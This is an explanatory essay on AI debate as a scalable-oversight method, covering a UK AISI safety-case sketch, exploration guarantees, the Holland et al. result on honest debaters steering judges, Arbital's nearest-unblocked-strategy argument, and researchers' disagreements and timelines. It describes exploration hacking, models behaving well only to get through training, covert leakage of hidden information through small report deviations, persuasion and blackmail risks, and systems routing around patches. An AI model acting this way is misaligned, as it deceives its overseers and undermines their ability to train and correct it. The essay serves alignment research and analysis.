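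This optimism about experiment is long-standing at the AI companies. In June 2026 Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast about a disagreement he had with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, when both worked at OpenAI. As Irving recalls it, Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers made it larger. Irving trusts such generalisation less, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

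Developers can change the data or the algorithm for a model like Sparrow and try again. The best reply to the experimenters is that a more capable system may not allow a second attempt. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models pass human ability, and all the existing evidence comes from before that point. Jeremy Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, objects to the comparison with engineering, arguing that AI researchers, unlike most engineers, cannot reason precisely about situations they have never seen.

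The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new institute led partly by cryptographers, makes a similar case from the history of cryptography. People used to invent ciphers, break them and patch them. Modern cryptographers instead define what security means and build schemes that meet the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions, and those schemes have withstood decades of attack. RESI argues that testing can find failures but cannot show that a whole class of them is absent.

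RESI's other example is early aviation, which relied on a "fly-fix-fly" approach until engineers could model turbulence well enough to design for it. Experimenters could reasonably say this example supports their side, since people flew, and learned from flying, long before they had the theory. But they could not assume that a failure of AI oversight would do as little damage as a plane crash did in 1910.

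### A written argument for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case for debate, which the institute's alignment team also published as a post. The team did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument from the sketch, and meant it to show what was missing.

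The system in the sketch does AI research inside the company that built it, on tasks that would take a person about 5 to 15 days. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They have to defend four claims:

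1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε after deployment.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Debate mainly supports the second claim, which requires rules that make honesty the best strategy for both debaters, including when they have realistic computing power. Obfuscated arguments would invalidate this claim. To prevent that, UK AISI relies on prover-estimator debate, which requires honest arguments to be stable.

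The second claim also needs good human input, meaning that people's rulings, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in debates. Rules about who speaks when can't guarantee this. UK AISI makes the assumption easier to meet by excluding value judgements and keeping to technical questions, where it expects people to have less systematic bias.

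### Exploration guarantees and continued training

The first claim can fail even if the rules are perfect, because training reinforces only what a model tries. A debater might know a winning counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning of it. This is called exploration hacking, where a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. To an observer, training would appear to have finished. Google DeepMind's debaters, for example, stopped improving partway through training, but we can't tell from the plateau alone whether they had run out of better strategies.

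UK AISI therefore asks for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not missing much available reward. One idea is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back, though the result could be the same if the critic were holding back. Another idea is to sample many outputs from a trusted model and use the best to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring.

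The team prefers this problem to detecting scheming, which is a vaguer notion, because developers can measure reward. But exploration is much more useful with a reliable judge, because a model that explores more thoroughly may simply find more of an unreliable judge's errors, so the guarantees cannot make up for poor human input.

Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees, and the team behind the sketch acknowledges that this part of the argument has little support. The team says it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium, and leaves the space for evidence blank. To show that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, the team cites a result about games small enough to write out as a table, but notes that debate is not such a game.

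Continued training is meant to support the third claim. After deployment, a model may face new kinds of questions, or it may have behaved well only to get through training. Every answer and action can therefore still be debated, and developers keep retraining the model on the verdicts. They use a finished paper only if it passes several debates in a row, but this requirement guards only against random errors.

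Retraining comes after the mistake, so the fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting. UK AISI uses Christiano's definition, under which the most harm any single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, must be small compared with the total value at stake. A low error rate alone does not ensure this. If a system takes 1,000 actions in each of 100 runs and 1% are wrong, each run may contain ten errors, or one run may contain all 1,000. The offline data centre and the resets are meant to limit the damage even in the second case.

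Separating these claims shows what each patch contributes. Guan and Hou's failed training runs count against the first claim, while Google DeepMind's word limit protects the judge and so is relevant to the second. Neither is evidence about the fourth. Many successful patches could all support the same claim and leave the others as weak as before.

Resolution continues this programme. Its founders call most methods at AI companies "essentially reactive", because the methods work without giving much insight into when they will fail. They want asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training protocol's chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level given enough training and data. They hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not expect a proof for neural networks themselves. Because the theories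 will be simplified, they think an experiment could add confidence even when there is a formal proof. They disagree with the experimenters more about how much a successful trial shows than about whether to run trials.

### Honest debates that reveal too much

The strongest objection to this approach is that a written argument covers only the risks its authors thought of. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) describes a risk that remains even if verdicts are guaranteed to be correct. A debater can usually win with many different true arguments, so it can choose which ones to use, and how to frame and order them, to affect what the judge learns about something other than the question being debated.

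Holland and colleagues model this with a debate in which one side reports probabilities and the other can challenge inaccurate reports. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, so the debater can shift its reports slightly according to a hidden fact. They prove that the total information revealed about this fact can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each round reveals very little.

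For example, suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time if a hidden fact is true and 49% of the time if it is false. After 100 flips, someone who uses the majority result to guess whether the fact is true will be right only about 58% of the time. After 10,000 flips, they will be right about 98% of the time, even though no single flip looks suspicious.

The proposed repair is to look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This leaves the debater less room to deviate but gives the judge more work. Holland and colleagues say it limits the strategy they studied without requiring transcripts to be confidential. Their result comes from a mathematical model and does not show that trained debaters would behave this way.

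The sketch still has a gap. UK AISI defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a system could meet that definition and still use its debates to influence the people who read them. The sketch mentions persuasion and blackmail as risks from the copy that talks to developers, but leaves them to a separate argument. Writing down the assumptions made this gap easier to see. A team with only a record of good verdicts would have had less reason to look for it.

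### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, doubts that patching can work against a sufficiently capable system. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the argument with a system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds other ways to reach its goal, and the programmers forbid them one by one.

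| What the system plans | What the programmers forbid |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Giving people any drug on the prohibited list |
| Invent a drug that is not on the list | Forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Using machines to do it |
| Pay people to administer heroin | Involuntary drugging by anyone |
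| Advertise heroin so that people choose to take it | Persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce opiates | Nothing, because they can no longer change the system |

In the original notation, a system with preferences Uᵢ settles on a plan Xᵢ that people dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, giving it new preferences Uᵢ₊₁, and its behaviour becomes acceptable. When the system grows more capable and can consider more plans, it settles on Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but just avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behaviour probably scored well by the system's own standard, so similar behaviour is likely to as well.

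Just before the last row of the table, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch will hold, because the system may not have found the next plan yet.

Arbital lists three conditions for the argument. The system must be searching for the option that best meets some criterion, so that it may find a similar option when one is blocked. The range of options must be too complicated for people to describe every option similar to a banned one. And people must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, since anyone can list every square. Chess fails the third, because a program can identify exactly which final positions are wins, so nobody has to patch the definition of winning.

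Debate training meets the first two conditions, because it searches for whatever wins and the number of possible arguments is enormous. Whether it meets the third depends on the judge. If the last step of a debate is a sum or a proof that a computer can check, the judge's standard is exact, as in chess. If the judge has to decide whether a critique was fair, there will be strategies close to fair critique that look fair but are not. When Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic turned to capital letters and accusations, which is roughly what the argument predicts. The verdicts still held up for the rest of the run, which the argument does not predict.

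Arbital's argument is also strongest against patches that forbid particular moves. Cross-examination is meant to make ambiguity useless, however the debater words it, rather than to forbid it. Arbital similarly recommends giving the system a conservative set of approved strategies instead of allowing everything except a list of banned ones.

The best reply to the Arbital page is a comment from a reader whom the article's author addresses as Paul. He agreed that adding ad hoc penalties to a maximiser "looks totally doomed", but took this as a reason to build systems that do not maximise an explicit objective written by people. He expected most reasonable researchers to do the same. The author suspected that a system trained on people's approval would also end up maximising over a rich space of options, but agreed to edit the article to clarify the conditions under which its argument applies.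 They still disagreed about whether advanced systems will meet those conditions.

Irving accepts that there will be a search for tricks, and his answer is to add an opponent that searches for them too. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote. Johnson would wait until enough opponents had left the chamber for a snack, then call it. Irving says that an equally skilled rival would have told everyone what Johnson was doing, and they would have changed the rule. On this view, an opponent finds each new trick as soon as it gives an advantage, so patching need not lag behind.

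The weak point in this comparison is that senators could see the trick was unfair once someone pointed it out, while a judge may not be able to see that an argument is wrong even after the critic says so. If the argument is obfuscated, the critic also cannot say where the error is.

### Irving and Yudkowsky in August 2026

Yudkowsky and Irving argued in person for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory, and discussed scalable oversight in the most depth. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began by taking turns stating beliefs they thought the other would reject. Yudkowsky started by saying that superalignment, the task of aligning systems much more capable than people, was more or less beyond current human institutions, or any close to them. Irving raised his hand high to show that he strongly disagreed.

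Irving's confidence is limited, though. Two months earlier he had told Reed that the companies' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, write that they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding. Both men therefore think present methods are not good enough to rely on, but they differ on whether people could design a better training game in time. Irving thinks this is possible and is trying to do it at Resolution.

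### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano's position is between theirs. He expects better graders to help for a few more generations of models, as experimenters hope, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Patel says the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

If the best single approach has even odds of working, the odds that at least one approach works can be better than even. Three approaches that each had a 40% chance and failed independently would give a 78% chance that at least one worked. Resolution's founders fund several lines of research at once with this in mind. But approaches that all depend on the same human judgements would tend to fail together, and the combined chance would then be much closer to 40%.

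Christiano's hope also depends heavily on automated research. If the next few generations of models find the solution, people will have to recognise it, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers are unreliable at this kind of judgement.

### Early warnings, human error and time

The experimenters' programme depends on dangerous flaws appearing early, in systems that are easy to test, and many have. Overlong critiques and late reversals emerged within single training runs, and a handful of people found obfuscated arguments without using AI. But these cases are not evidence against flaws that only a more capable system could exploit, which are the kind Yudkowsky's argument is about. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

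Researchers could make some progress on this question by using small models to predict which flaws the next generation will show, then checking. A run of correct predictions would support the experimenters' view, while a serious surprise would support Yudkowsky's. Even then, the correct predictions would not cover systems beyond human ability. Resolution sets out plans for scaled-down experiments that deliberately try to reproduce the problems of such systems.

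Researchers also disagree about whether human error can be bounded. Experimenters can measure a judge's error rate on questions whose answers they know. UK AISI needs more than that, because a dishonest debater gains by steering towards questions that people get wrong, so the error rate on an ordinary sample may be far too low. If researchers could bound errors even under such steering, the nearest unblocked strategy argument would be much weaker, since a system would find few other errors to exploit. None of the three camps has such a bound. UK AISI assumes one exists, while Yudkowsky's third condition in effect implies that nobody can find one for anything as complicated as human values.

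Researchers agree that time matters, but their estimates of how much remains differ widely. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but allows that it could take 10 or 20. Resolution's founders point out that organisations sharing ideas every six months would get very few cycles, which on Irving's main estimate means four to six. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, which would leave two cycles. Researchers took four and a half years to get from a clear description of the obfuscated arguments problem to a partial repair.

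Bensinger and colleagues expect AI to move quickly from human level to superintelligence. They note that Go AI went in about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. That would have left little time to update a protocol patched for the weaker system. RESI answers "it has to be" when asked whether its own slower, foundational approach is fast enough.

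The camps largely agree that more time would help them all. Irving wants governments to slow AI development now, and thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could achieve much of the slowdown by agreement. Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research from theft. Bensinger and colleagues call for an aggressive policy response.
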